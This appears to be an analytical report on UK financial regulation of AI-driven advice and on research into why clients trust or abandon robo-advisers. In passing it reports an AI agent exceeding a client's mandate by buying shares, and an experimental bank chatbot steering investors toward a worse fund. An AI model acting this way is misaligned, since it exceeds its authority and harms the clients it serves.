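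In its response to Mills's call for evidence, the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026), which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, urged the FCA to issue guidance reinforcing that consumers can ask for human review and a plain-English explanation when AI has influenced an outcome. It also wanted clear expectations about how a case reaches a person. It was partly concerned that rigid rules in the software firms use to sort incoming cases could filter out customers whose vulnerability is complex or unusual. These customers may be the least able to insist on dealing with a person, even though they may need to most.

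In *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services*, Citizens Advice supported calls for a statutory duty to explain AI-driven decisions and wanted regulation to give consumers access to readable records of them. An explanation would help Helen even if no person had reviewed her case. If it listed the facts behind her recommendation, she could see that her debt was missing and ask the firm to reconsider.

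### Who is accountable

Mills cites statements by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, that AI systems have no legal personality and that nobody can sue or prosecute them. Responsibility stays with the authorised firm.

The Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals responsible for particular areas of a firm's business. The firm applies for FCA approval of each senior manager and sets out their responsibilities in a formal document. The manager must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches of the rules in their area.

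If the FCA investigated why Helen's questionnaire had no question about debt, the firm would have to explain why it gave unsuitable advice. The manager responsible for the advice service would have to show what they had done to prevent it, such as asking how staff had tested the questionnaire or following up earlier complaints. The error alone would not prove that the manager had failed to take reasonable steps.

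Senior managers must understand a model well enough to oversee and challenge its use, but the FCA does not expect them to master every technical detail. The regulator considers it good practice for them to own the risks from the design stage. Some firms instead introduced AI tools before deciding who would govern them. National Law Review reports that when problems appeared, staff at those firms had no clear way to escalate issues or challenge decisions.

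Personal accountability may also discourage firms from treating penalties as a business cost. Mills argues that because the regime holds individuals to account as well as the company, it could restrain firms tempted to pursue growth regardless of the consequences in a technological race.

Mills judges that the regime works well when people use AI as a tool, work alongside it or make decisions based on its recommendations. It is harder to apply when people only authorise what an AI has prepared, and harder still when the AI acts within set limits while people monitor it. The responsible manager remains accountable but may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control. Models can change over time and may be too opaque for anyone to reconstruct a particular decision. Even software that follows fixed rules can go wrong unnoticed for years, as Betterment's did.

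No firm that responded to Mills wanted to change this approach to accountability, but several respondents asked for clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable steps. Mills expects that future models may be easier to explain, and that better testing and monitoring tools could give managers stronger evidence of control.

Most uses of AI agents in finance may not yet strain the regulatory regime. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. These figures do not describe the whole sector.

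The FCA has also confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. From near-miss reports, the FCA could learn about faults that reviewers caught in time. Without them, it might not notice that a firm's staff were repeatedly correcting a poor system's mistakes, because the clients would be satisfied.

### How a client gets redress

Parliament set up the Financial Ombudsman Service under a law passed in 2000 to resolve complaints quickly and informally, as an alternative to the courts. A client who thinks a robo-adviser gave her unsuitable advice complains to the firm first and can then go to the ombudsman. She does not need to show that a person made the mistake.

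In February 2026 the Financial Ombudsman Service was receiving very few complaints about firms' use of AI. That is weak evidence that the systems work well. Helen might blame a loss on the market without learning that her questionnaire had left out her debt, and a client who does complain may not know that AI was involved.

To judge such a case, the ombudsman needs to know what the system did. It asked the FCA to make firms explain how AI contributed to an outcome and how the decision fits broad rules such as the Consumer Duty. It also wanted clearer expectations for record keeping, and for disputes in which a customer's AI agent dealt with a firm's chatbot without human involvement. The two systems' records might then be the only evidence of what was agreed.

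Consumers also use AI to write their complaints. The ombudsman estimated from an early analysis of a small sample that AI had contributed to up to 35% of responses to its initial assessments. AI can help people who struggle with English or find it hard to organise their evidence. But some submissions cite laws or past decisions that do not exist, and caseworkers have to check them. Some professional representatives have sent about 200 pages in reply to a provisional decision of six to eight pages.

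According to the FCA's perimeter report of March 2026, some customers of appointed representatives cannot use the ombudsman in certain circumstances. Appointed representatives, which include some advisers and apps, carry on regulated business under another firm's authorisation. The Treasury consulted in February 2026 on closing this gap where the authorised firm is not liable for the harm. Until the gap is closed, clients of such an app need to check which activities the authorised firm has accepted responsibility for.

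The government is also changing the ombudsman's legal framework. Its *Review of the Financial Ombudsman Service* (2026) concluded that the service needed changes to stop it acting as a "quasi-regulator" and to align it more closely with the FCA. This matters for AI because, under broad rules, the ombudsman may have to decide in individual complaints what counts as adequate oversight of an automated adviser if the FCA does not define it.

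### When an agent acts for the client

If Helen lets an AI agent switch her savings whenever it finds a better rate, she consents once, but the agent may then make hundreds of decisions. Mills warns that a single consent may not be enough for such continuing action, and that clients may suffer harm before they notice it. Payment rules are also a practical obstacle, because they are based on a person approving each payment.

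Mills recommends that the FCA define minimum conditions for agents that act for consumers. Each agent would need a verifiable mandate setting out what it could do, within what limits, and how the client could withdraw permission. It would also need an identity linked to the client, and firms would have to keep evidence of its actions. For example, Helen might authorise an agent to move up to £2,000 a month between savings accounts in her own name, but not to invest the money or borrow. If the agent bought shares, the firm could see from its records that it had exceeded its authority.

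A mandate would not always settle who should pay for a mistake. An agent might stay within Helen's limits and still move her savings to an account with a withdrawal penalty because it misread the terms. The loss could result from the agent's error, an unclear description by the bank or a mandate that was too broad. Mills therefore wants the FCA to clarify how liability applies when several companies are involved in one decision.

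He proposes developing the standards through Open Finance, a programme that lets customers share financial data with other firms. The main drawback is that agents may spread before the standards are ready. The FCA has said it will work with industry, other regulators and AI developers on a framework for agents' identity, authority and accountability. It gave no deadline, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

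### Why general-purpose chatbots often fall outside the rules

A company needs FCA authorisation when it carries out a specified activity, involving a specified product or investment, by way of business. Personal investment advice is one such activity, while general information usually is not. This boundary, called the regulatory perimeter, depends on what the company does, not on the technology it uses. The Treasury defines the perimeter, and the FCA can recommend changes.

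The FCA says that people who ask general-purpose chatbots about money are not receiving regulated advice. They therefore have no protection from the ombudsman or from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which can compensate customers when an authorised firm fails. An AI model deployed specifically to give financial advice probably is regulated. The same model could therefore be regulated in an investment app and unregulated in a general chatbot, even if it gave the same answer in both.

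The distinction between giving information and making a personal recommendation is hardest to apply when a user supplies personal details. If a user asks how an ISA works, a chatbot gives information. If the user enters their income, their debts and their plan to buy a flat, then asks what to do with £20,000, the answer may closely resemble a personal recommendation. If they follow it, the effect on them is much the same whether or not the provider intended the chatbot to give financial advice.

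Some lawyers and commentators doubt that the current rules exclude such conversations. Fatchett, in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argues that the FCA's conclusion needs serious scrutiny, but accepts that there are real legal complications. Mills also considers the boundary unclear, and asks the FCA to examine how the "by way of business" test applies to general-purpose tools and how the rules on advice, financial promotions and arranging deals apply to a continuing conversation.

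A chatbot provider outside the FCA's boundary is still subject to other laws. Consumer protection law may sometimes offer a remedy, and the Competition and Markets Authority can act under consumer and digital markets legislation. But Mills cites a 2025 Law Commission paper that found the effectiveness of consumer law in AI cases can depend on the context. Helen would have to work out which law applied and perhaps go to court, whereas a client of an authorised adviser can normally use the ombudsman for free.

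### The case for extending the rules

The main argument for extending the rules to general-purpose chatbots is that an unsuitable investment costs a client the same amount whether a chatbot or a regulated robo-adviser suggested it. Few users realise that only the robo-adviser comes with a formal route to redress.

Regulated firms also made an argument about competition, telling Mills that the rules stop them from offering the kind of personalised help that chatbots already give. Targeted support, for example, only allows suggestions for groups, while a chatbot can respond to one person's details without meeting the same obligations. PIMFA, a trade body for wealth managers and advisers, wants any change to preserve a level playing field, according to Investment International's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*. The difference in obligations is real,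 even though PIMFA's members would benefit from tighter rules on their competitors.

The way chatbot providers make money could strengthen the case. Mills expects that subscriptions, referral fees, paid placement and preferential routing could develop before regulators adapt. A provider that earned a fee whenever a user opened an investment account would have a reason to favour that account. UKCFA's *AI, the Regulatory Perimeter, and the Next Retail Investment Trap* warns that tightening the rules for regulated firms would not change incentives outside the regulatory perimeter.

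Critics also doubt that regulators will act in time. In January 2026, MPs on the Treasury Committee said the FCA and the Bank of England had taken a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to potentially serious harm, according to Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review*. The Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, later said regulators must keep asking whether rules that apply to every technology remain sufficient as AI improves.

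Mills asks the FCA to consider a review of the boundary within three to six months of his report, a period that ends on 6 January 2027. The review would examine how people use general-purpose tools for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debts, what harm results, and whether the law needs to change. He does not recommend regulating every chatbot immediately.

He also describes a narrower option, the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury bring a particular activity under FCA rules without requiring the company to become an authorised firm. The FCA might require a chatbot provider to disclose payments for recommending an investment, without imposing the full suitability rules on every conversation about money. This would deal with hidden incentives, but it would not by itself make the advice suitable or give Helen access to the ombudsman.

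Full suitability rules would be harder to apply. A provider would need to find out enough about each user before making a recommendation, or block answers that too closely resembled one. Many people who cannot afford an adviser might then lose useful explanations along with the risky suggestions. Any extension therefore has to specify which answers or commercial arrangements it covers.

### The FCA's case for clarifying the boundary

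The FCA responded to Mills in October 2026. Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, said that the regulator's answer was to "make the existing boundary clearer" rather than simply to expand its remit, according to COVER's *AI blurring the line between regulated and unregulated financial advice*. She called on AI providers to add clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers when their tools produce financial information or advice.

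The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, had already said in June that legislation would never keep up with technology, as PYMNTS reported in *FCA Boss Warns AI is Moving Faster Than The Law* (2026). He thought the FCA would still need detailed rules in some areas, but that in others it should work with firms and act before Parliament changed the law. He pointed out that buy now, pay later lending had taken about six years to come under FCA regulation.

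That example supports both sides. It suggests that a chatbot rule begun now might arrive after the products have changed, but also that consumers could go without protection for years if the FCA waits for strong evidence of harm before seeking new powers.

Rathi told the Treasury Committee on 13 October that the FCA's priority was to make full use of its existing powers and work with other regulators. He accepted that the boundary for AI and advice might eventually have to change, but said this was a question for society and Parliament, according to Legal 500. The FCA can recommend that the government change the boundary, but cannot change it itself.

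Providers could add disclaimers without waiting for legislation, and users would keep access to general financial information. A clear notice might lead Helen to check a chatbot's suggestion with an authorised adviser before she invests, but it would not correct the suggestion or give her a right to compensation. Mondaq notes that the FCA has not said whether its request is voluntary or whether it might seek to impose a requirement later.

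The FCA has not ruled out wider change. It said it was building six of Mills's seven priority recommendations into its current work, including the one to secure and adapt the boundary. It did not adopt the seventh, a public-interest AI service to help people manage money, and will build on existing projects instead. Such a service could have given people an alternative to commercial chatbots.

Mills also suggests that if AI becomes more capable and less prone to error, the FCA could reconsider whether to let regulated firms tailor their help more closely to individuals, through targeted support or other measures. Helen could then get more personal suggestions from her bank and keep her right to complain. This would weaken one reason to use an unregulated chatbot, but it would not help people who continued to use one.

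The main differences under the UK's financial rules depend on who provides the service:

| Service | Must a person approve each recommendation? | Can the client demand a person? | Who is accountable? | What redress exists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, portfolio management or targeted support from an authorised firm | No | No general right, but support must meet the client's needs | The firm and the responsible senior manager | Complaint to the firm, then normally the ombudsman |
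| Chatbot built specifically to give financial advice | No | As above, if the provider is authorised | The provider, which probably needs authorisation | As above if authorised; otherwise no access to the ombudsman |
| General-purpose chatbot | No | No | The provider may be liable under general law, but does not answer to the FCA for advice | No ombudsman or compensation scheme; consumer law may help |

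## Why clients refuse or follow an algorithm's advice

Financial rules make an authorised firm responsible for its automated advice, but clients decide whether to sign up for it and whether to act on it. Researchers often attribute refusal to algorithm aversion. Investment experiments have produced conflicting evidence of this aversion, partly because some measured people's opinions of algorithms while others measured their behaviour.

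### Trusting, enrolling and following

A client can enrol with a robo-adviser, follow a particular recommendation, or report trusting the service in a survey, and each can happen without the others. Someone who trusts robo-advisers in general might never get round to opening an account. A client who has given a firm standing permission to trade might lose trust in the robo-adviser but still hold the portfolio it chose, because leaving takes effort.

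Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026), in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, measured enrolment and later behaviour separately. In May 2022 they invited 1,000 people, broadly similar to the UK population in age and income, to join a ten-week investment exercise with £50 of experimental money, and promised to pay 100 randomly chosen participants the final value of their portfolios. One group would invest unaided, a second would receive weekly advice from a robo-adviser set to each participant's risk tolerance, and a third would have the robo-adviser carry out its recommendation each week unless the participant overrode it.

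Offering a robo-adviser made no difference to enrolment, which was between 79% and 81% in all three groups. But by week ten, 39% of the unaided investors held only the exercise's equivalent of cash, compared with 25% of those who received advice and 0.4% of those whose robo-adviser invested automatically. Lambrecht and colleagues estimate that automatic investing was worth almost £7.50 more to a participant than investing unaided.

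The groups may not have differed in trust, because they had different defaults. In the first week the exercise put all of the first two groups' money into cash, where it stayed if they did nothing. Participants in the third group who did nothing got the robo-adviser's portfolio, and only 56% of that group opened the platform in the final week. The cash figures also exaggerate the difference in risk, because the robo-adviser kept 93% of the most cautious investors' money in cash from week four. Returns in the exercise were extreme, with cash losing 10% a week, so the £7.50 is a poor guide to the gain in a real account.

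Enrolment can also rise without any change in trust. Lambrecht and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Reher and Sokolinski in which more middle-class investors joined a bank's robo-adviser after the bank lowered the minimum balance.

### Where the idea of algorithm aversion came from

Much of the later research starts from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies with 2,367 participants. None of the tasks involved investing. In three studies, participants used application data to forecast how well business students had done, and in the other two they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Before the paid round, some participants saw how a statistical model's forecasts compared with the right answers, some made forecasts and saw their own results, some did both, and some did neither. They then chose whether their bonus, at most $10 in the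 laboratory and $1 online, would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's (usually their own, but in one study another person's).

Human forecasters made errors 15–29% larger than the model's in the student task and 90–97% larger in the airline task. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. In three of the four studies that tested this, even those who had seen the model beat the human were significantly less likely to choose it.

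The size of the effect varied considerably. In the first student study, the published test results imply a correlation of about 0.38 between seeing both sets of forecasts and rejecting the model (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). In the airline studies, where the model's advantage was much larger, the correlation was only 0.12 to 0.15. The stakes were also low. Participants in the first study who relied on their own forecasts gave up about 40 cents on average.

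Participants judged the model's mistakes more harshly than their own. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own mistakes, which were larger than the model's, did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves.

Dietvorst and colleagues found that people became averse to the model after seeing its results. Before that, they had more confidence in the model than in the human. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, likewise found that people preferred algorithmic to human judgement, mostly in non-financial tasks and before any feedback. If the same pattern held for robo-advisers, clients would sign up readily but might leave after the first bad quarter, since even a suitable portfolio sometimes loses money. Both papers are dated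 in one respect, because they tested simple statistical tools years before people could discuss their savings with a chatbot.

### Tests with investments

*Robo-investment aversion* (Niszczota and Kaszás, 2020) tested the idea with 3,828 online participants. The effect sizes below are differences, in standard deviations, between participants' responses to humans and to algorithms. A negative figure means participants favoured the human.

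| Study | Participants | What they did | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 466 | Rated whether a manager should be free to exclude morally controversial shares | −0.25 |
| 2 | 1,231 | Did the same for either controversial or ordinary industries | −0.58 |
| 3 | 683 | Rated freedom to exclude controversial shares or buy more of them | −0.81 |
| 4 | 705 | Chose humans or an algorithm to forecast share prices, with a bonus for picking the more accurate | +0.08 |
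| 5 | 743 | Made a similar choice after reading that both had performed about equally well, with no such bonus | −0.30 |

The average across the five studies was −0.39, a modest preference for humans, but it combines answers to different questions. In the first three studies, participants said whether an algorithm should have the authority to make decisions that often involved moral questions. A person could object to that and still use a robo-adviser that buys index funds. When participants chose an adviser with money at stake, 52% chose the algorithm.

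In the fifth study, 57% chose the humans. Niszczota and Kaszás suggest that participants in the fourth study expected the algorithm to be more accurate, and that the preference for humans returned once participants read that it wasn't. That is plausible, but the fifth study also removed the bonus for choosing well, so either change could explain the result.

Lambrecht and colleagues also cite a 2022 experiment on delegated investing by Germann and Merkle, who found no strong preference for either a human fund manager or an algorithm. Germann and Merkle recruited 114 German students. In each session, the student with the best scores in finance and mathematics acted as fund manager. The others chose ten times whether this student or an algorithm would invest for them, and they could watch both invest. Each time, the manager and the algorithm made six picks between a bond that paid €3 and a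 share that paid either €5 or €1. Investors received the result of one randomly chosen round, minus fees.

In Germann and Merkle's experiment with students, 56% chose the algorithm over the human at the start and 63% at the end when fees were equal. Participants were not significantly quicker to abandon the algorithm than the human after a mistake, contrary to what Dietvorst and colleagues' results would predict. However, the experiment could have missed a bias of less than about 10 percentage points, and students may be more open to algorithms than older clients. Germann and Merkle also analysed a 2019 survey of 2,061 German adults, of whom only 29% had heard of investment algorithms, so low enrolment at the time may have had more to do with lack of awareness than aversion.

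Other experiments do find reluctance to rely on algorithms. In *Algorithm Aversion as an obstacle in the establishment of robo advisors*, participants let a robo-adviser decide in only about 40% of cases, although it always made the best choice.

### Why the results conflict

People's willingness to use an algorithm depends partly on the alternative. Germann and Merkle's students could not invest for themselves, so overconfidence could not draw them away from the algorithm. Across the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants were more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was another person than when it was themselves. Aversion to an algorithm may therefore partly be a wish to keep control, which would also put some clients off a human manager. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, later found that people would use an imperfect algorithm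 if they could modify it even slightly.

Bizer and Filiz (2024), in *Casting out the devil with beelzebub*, found that people were less willing to use an algorithm demonstrably better than a human expert when their decision could lose them money. In many experiments, participants can earn a bonus but can't lose money, so these studies may understate how reluctant clients are to use an algorithm when their savings are at stake.

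Acceptance also depends on timing, because people who choose only once may not yet have learned much about the algorithm or themselves. Filiz found in *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience* that aversion declined over 40 rounds of share forecasts with feedback. In a 2025 experiment by Gaudeul and Giannetti, summarised by Lambrecht and colleagues, whether traders adopted an algorithm depended mainly on how their results without its advice compared with their results with it.

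Given these differences, a general dislike of algorithms is a poor explanation for a firm's low enrolment. The firm would need to find out whether people had heard of the service, could afford it, expected it to perform well or wanted to decide for themselves.

### Justified trust and compliance

A firm can try to get more clients to accept its advice by presenting it differently, without improving it. Trust is justified when it depends on the quality of the advice, so that clients follow sound recommendations and reject unsound ones. Compliance is the share of all recommendations that clients follow, whether sound or unsound.

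Suppose 60% of clients who receive sound advice follow it, and 40% of those who receive unsound advice do. A friendlier screen might raise these figures to 75% and 55%, which increases compliance but leaves the gap at 20 points. A warning about missing information might change them to 70% and 30%, which doubles the gap to 40 points. If half the advice is sound, overall compliance is 50% with or without the warning, so a firm that tracked only acceptance would see no benefit from it.

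Few experiments can measure this gap, because most give participants only good advice. Lambrecht and colleagues, for example, designed their robo-adviser to give optimal advice. *Transparency Features in Robo-Advice* (Jonaityte, 2026), a draft review of ways to make such services more open, started with 1,000 records but bases its findings on seven studies that the author could read in full. It is a useful overview but offers little evidence on any one method.

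### Explanations, past accuracy and uncertainty

An explanation helps a client judge advice if it includes something they can check, such as the facts behind the recommendation. A description of how the algorithm balances risk and return might reassure Helen, but it would not reveal that her debt was missing. The nearest evidence in Jonaityte's review is a 2024 experiment by Kramer and colleagues with online pension dashboards. The dashboards can change what people know and expect about their pensions, but the experiment did not test whether people could recognise poor advice. Clients also accept advice without much explanation. Lambrecht and colleagues told participants little more than that an algorithm calibrated to their preferences had set their investments, and almost nobody in the automatic group moved entirely to cash.

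Evidence of past accuracy can help more directly. Jonaityte reviews experiments by Daschner and Obermaier in which bad advice sharply reduced trust, but participants did not necessarily trust near-perfect advice more than moderately accurate advice. You, Yang and Li found that a short summary of an algorithm's performance could raise trust without reducing use of its advice, whereas a detailed version could overload people and make them follow the advice less.

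Investment returns are a much worse guide to quality than a record of correct forecasts. Germann and Merkle separated each manager's skill, meaning sensible decisions given what was known at the time, from luck in the payoffs. Luck was responsible for 65% of the cases in which one manager beat the other in a round. Participants responded strongly to luck but showed no significant response to skill, although they could see every decision. A robo-adviser that advertises a good year could therefore win clients without giving them a reason to trust it. A firm could instead show how often independent reviewers judged its past recommendations suitable.

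None of the seven studies tested a statement of uncertainty. Jonaityte expects that such statements could make clients' expectations more realistic or just make the advice feel riskier. Jonaityte proposes comparing two approaches: showing clients only a range of outcomes, and also telling them what to do when uncertainty is high.

Robo-advisers already show clients some kinds of uncertainty. *Robo-advice and the future of delegated investment* (Merkle, 2020) describes services that simulate a portfolio's possible outcomes, and cites earlier research in which such displays improved people's grasp of risk and return. These simulations show how a portfolio might perform, but not how likely it is to be wrong for the client. Helen could understand that a 30% fall in shares would cost her £3,600 and still not realise that she should pay off her card first.

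### Fees, conflicts and access to a person

Visible fees strongly affected choices in Germann and Merkle's experiment. Only 13% of participants initially chose the human manager when the human cost €1 more than the algorithm, and only 15% chose the algorithm when it cost €1 more. Most chose well in both cases, because the algorithm earned on average just €0.58 more per round than the human, less than the €1 difference in fees. The evidence that clear prices help clients choose is among the strongest for any method firms use, although this experiment made comparison unusually easy.

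Outside the laboratory, visible fees can also deter people from taking useful advice. Merkle cites a 2010 UK consumer survey in which two-thirds of people said they would pay nothing for financial advice and another 20% said they would pay less than £100. The typical investor was already paying more than that through charges deducted from investments, where the total is hard to see. A firm that replaced a hidden charge with a smaller but visible one could therefore lose clients.

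The review includes no direct test of the effects of disclosing conflicts of interest. A client who is told that a firm earns more from one fund has a reason to compare it with others, but still has to find a cheaper fund and recognise that it is equivalent. A list of every fund and its annual charge would help more than a general statement that conflicts may exist.

Access to a person seems to raise compliance more reliably than it improves decisions. Jonaityte reports an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which adding a human in the loop made people more willing to use automated recommendations but made the resulting decisions less accurate. At the German savings bank, a banker's involvement also led customers to follow the advice more often, although the review had not made it more accurate. Talking to someone who knows the case and can answer questions about it could still help a client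 judge the advice, but a notice that an expert has checked the recommendation does not help the client judge it.

### A name and a human manner

Some firms give their robo-adviser a name, a face and a conversational style. Back, Morana and Spann (2023), in *When do robo-advisors make us better investors?*, tested whether this helps people avoid the disposition effect, the tendency to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. One explanation for the effect is that selling at a loss means admitting a mistake.

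In the first study, 195 participants in a German laboratory traded six assets over ten rounds, and their pay depended on their results. Each asset's price rose by 6% or fell by 5% in every round. Some assets had better odds of rising than others, but participants did not know which ones. The asset that had risen most was the most likely to have the best odds, so the robo-adviser always recommended buying it and selling the rest. About half the participants could ask this adviser, called Charles, for help through a chat window.

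Participants with access to Charles took 23% of their opportunities to sell at a loss, compared with 14% in the group without it. Both groups sold about as many of their winning assets. The portfolios of those with access ended up worth about 19 cents more on average. But 20 of the 96 people who could ask for advice never did, and the group as a whole still kept far more losing assets than the best strategy would have.

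A second study compared a human-like adviser with a plain button marked "Recommendation" that gave the same advice. People asked the human-like adviser for help less often and held on to losing investments more. When both versions sent advice automatically, the difference disappeared. Back and colleagues suggest that asking a human-like adviser for help can make people feel incompetent or dependent, much as asking a human can.

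The human manner may have had the opposite effect on people who did ask for advice. An earlier draft, *Do Robo-Advisors Make Us Better Investors?* (Back, Morana and Spann, 2021), reported that these people were more likely to follow the human-like adviser than the plain version. A firm that measured only how often clients followed advice they had requested would conclude that the name and chat window worked, and would miss the people who stopped asking.

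The advice always followed the same profit-maximising rule, so following it more often was a good strategy. The results therefore provide no evidence that a human manner helps clients tell good advice from bad. If Charles had recommended an overpriced fund, the same willingness to follow the advice would have cost participants money. Findings on trust are also mixed in the other research that Back and colleagues cite. One study found that a name made a robo-adviser less credible, while another found that human-like features increased trust.

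### When persuasion helps and harms

The case for persuading clients is that people who leave large sums in cash for decades may lose much of the money's value to inflation, and those who would gain most from a robo-adviser are often the hardest to attract. Merkle likens good human advisers to "money doctors", whose reassurance gives people the confidence to take sensible risks. He also cites research suggesting that even advice from someone with a conflict of interest may sometimes be better than none. On this view, many people are worse off when a firm refuses to use a friendly manner or a helpful default, because their savings stay in cash, which is itself a default that few of them deliberately chose.

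Methods that get clients to follow an algorithm's advice also work when the advice is unsuitable. A default keeps people invested through inertia, whatever the quality of the portfolio. In the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, a chatbot presented as the bank's own steered investors towards a fund that was always the worse choice. Lambrecht and colleagues cite experimental evidence that the more clients trust a money manager, the more risk they ask the manager to take.

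Whether persuasion helps on average depends on how much of the advice is sound. Let q be the share that is sound, G the gain to a client who follows sound advice and L the loss to one who follows unsound advice. If persuasion raises acceptance of both kinds equally, clients gain overall when

q·G > (1 − q)·L

Suppose suitable investments earn a client £400 a year more than cash. Helen loses about £1,200 a year if she puts £6,000 into investments that return 4% instead of clearing her card debt at 24%. With these figures, persuading clients to follow advice produces a net gain only if more than 75% of the advice is sound. If 90% is sound, every 100 additional clients who follow it gain a net £24,000 a year between them, but ten of them lose £1,200 each.

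Suitability is a duty to each client, so the firm cannot defend persuasion by citing the £24,000 and offsetting Helen's loss against the gains of people whose advice was right. It could also have avoided much of the harm by asking about debts before it encouraged anyone to invest. The argument for persuasion is therefore much stronger when the firm has already checked that the advice fits the client, and weaker when the firm earns more from one answer than another.

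A firm can test a new default, name or explanation before using it on real clients. It could show volunteers a mix of sound and deliberately flawed recommendations, with no real money at stake, and record how often they follow each kind. If the change raises acceptance of both kinds equally, it has made people more compliant but no better at judging the advice.

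## Human contact after joining and the decision to stay

A client who has accepted automated advice can still abandon it later. For example, if shares fall by 30% soon after she joins, she might close her account and move everything to cash, and would then miss any recovery. A hybrid adviser lets her talk to a person before she decides.

Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2025), in *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation*, studied how much that person matters, using records from 2014 to 2018. They disclosed in a 2023 draft that the service was Personal Advisor Services, run by the US fund manager Vanguard, which employed Greig. Its clients had previously managed their own investments. They were 64 on average, and half had more than about $479,000 in the service, so they had far more at stake than Helen.

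### An algorithm for the portfolio and a person for the client

The algorithm used each client's age, finances, goals and preferences to draw up a financial plan. It then placed the client on one of five investment paths, each with its own mix of shares and bonds. A human adviser explained the plan, completed the sign-up and stayed in touch afterwards. The adviser could also help with matters like tax and debt.

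Rossi and Utkus (2020), in *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?*, noted that advisers at the same service had some room to adjust a plan at the start, within standard limits. This hardly affected results in practice, since adding the adviser's identity to Greig and colleagues' statistical model of clients' returns explained almost nothing more. Better portfolios therefore would not explain why one adviser kept more clients than another. This makes the study unusually good evidence on whether human involvement makes clients willing to keep following investment advice, though it offers little evidence on whether that involvement improves the advice.

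Vanguard assigned new clients to advisers by workload, matching the times a client could take a first call with the times advisers were free. It did not consider how good an adviser was at keeping clients, so assignment was close to random. Clients of the two kinds of adviser that the study compared had similar portfolios and past returns, but differed slightly in average age (64.5 and 65.7) and in the share who were men (58% and 62%). Adjusting for these differences barely changed the results.

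### Measuring an adviser's success without counting the client

To compare advisers, the researchers needed a score for how well each one kept clients. They used a leave-one-out measure, which ignores the client whose behaviour they want to explain:

score = other clients of the same adviser who stayed ÷ all other clients of that adviser

If Helen's adviser has 100 other clients and 95 of them stay, the adviser's score for Helen is 95%, whether or not she leaves. If her own decision counted, her departure would lower the score, so low scores would be correlated with departures even if advisers made no difference.

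Greig and colleagues split the advisers at the median score. Below, "stronger" refers to advisers in the upper half and "weaker" to those in the lower half. The labels describe only how well advisers keep clients, which might reflect better teaching, kinder listening or more effective selling.

### How many clients stayed

Most clients stayed with the service, whether their adviser was stronger or weaker. After one year, it had kept 96.2% of the stronger advisers' clients and 95.5% of the weaker advisers' clients. After three years, it had kept 90.6% and 86.8%. At any given time, a client with a stronger adviser was about 25% less likely to leave than a client with a weaker one.

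The difference was larger after losses. The 2023 draft compared months after the US stock market rose with months after it fell. The 2025 version used each client's own returns instead. The table gives the percentage of clients who left in a month.

| Measure of recent results | Weaker adviser, after a gain | Weaker adviser, after a loss | Stronger adviser, after a gain | Stronger adviser, after a loss |
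|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market return in the previous month (2023) | 0.37% | 0.51% | 0.28% | 0.30% |
| Client's return in the previous month (2025) | 0.45% | 0.58% | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| Client's average return since joining (2025) | 0.44% | 0.62% | 0.33% | 0.43% |

One bad month barely changed how often clients of stronger advisers left, but clients of weaker advisers left noticeably more often. When a client's average return since joining was negative, departures rose by about 30% even among clients of stronger advisers, compared with about 40% among clients of weaker advisers (last row).

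The text of the 2023 draft misprints the effect as ten times its actual size. It gives the reduction in departures with a stronger adviser as 0.86% a month, which is impossible because only 0.37% of the weaker advisers' clients were leaving. The draft's calculation uses the correct figure, 0.086 percentage points.

The effects are small in absolute terms. Of 10,000 clients with weaker advisers, about 51 would leave in the month after a market fall, compared with about 30 of 10,000 with stronger ones. The kind of adviser a client has therefore barely helps predict whether that client will leave in a particular month. For a firm with tens of thousands of clients, the difference still amounts to a meaningful number of departures.

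### How reassurance could soften a bad year

Greig and colleagues explain the pattern partly through learning. A new client does not know how much better the service will do than investing alone. She starts with a belief about this and revises it after each result:

new belief = old belief + w × (result − old belief)

The weight w determines how far one result moves her. For the first result it is

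w = τy ÷ (τ0 + τy)

Here τ0 is the precision of her starting belief and τy is the precision of a single result as a guide to the service's quality. Precision is the inverse of variance, so a confident client has a high τ0 and reacts less to any one result. The precision of her belief grows with every result she sees, so later results change it less than early ones.

The researchers estimated τ0 from how sharply clients' departures responded to returns. In the 2025 version, a client who starts with a stronger adviser is as confident as if she had already seen about 20 years of performance data, compared with about 12 years for a client who starts with a weaker one. If one year of returns counts as one unit of precision, w is 1/21, or 4.8%, with the stronger adviser and 1/13, or 7.7%, with the weaker one. A annual return 20 points below expectations then lowers the first client's belief by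 about 0.95 points and the second's by about 1.54.

Suppose both clients at first expect the service to earn 2.5 points a year more than they could earn alone, roughly the figure used in the model. After a year in which returns are 20 points below what each expected, the stronger adviser's client still expects an advantage of about 1.5 points, and the weaker adviser's client expects about 1 point. If returns are 20 points below their new expectations the next year, the stronger adviser's client still expects an advantage of about 0.6 points, but the weaker adviser's client expects to do about 0.5 points worse than on her own. She might still stay if she values other parts of the service.

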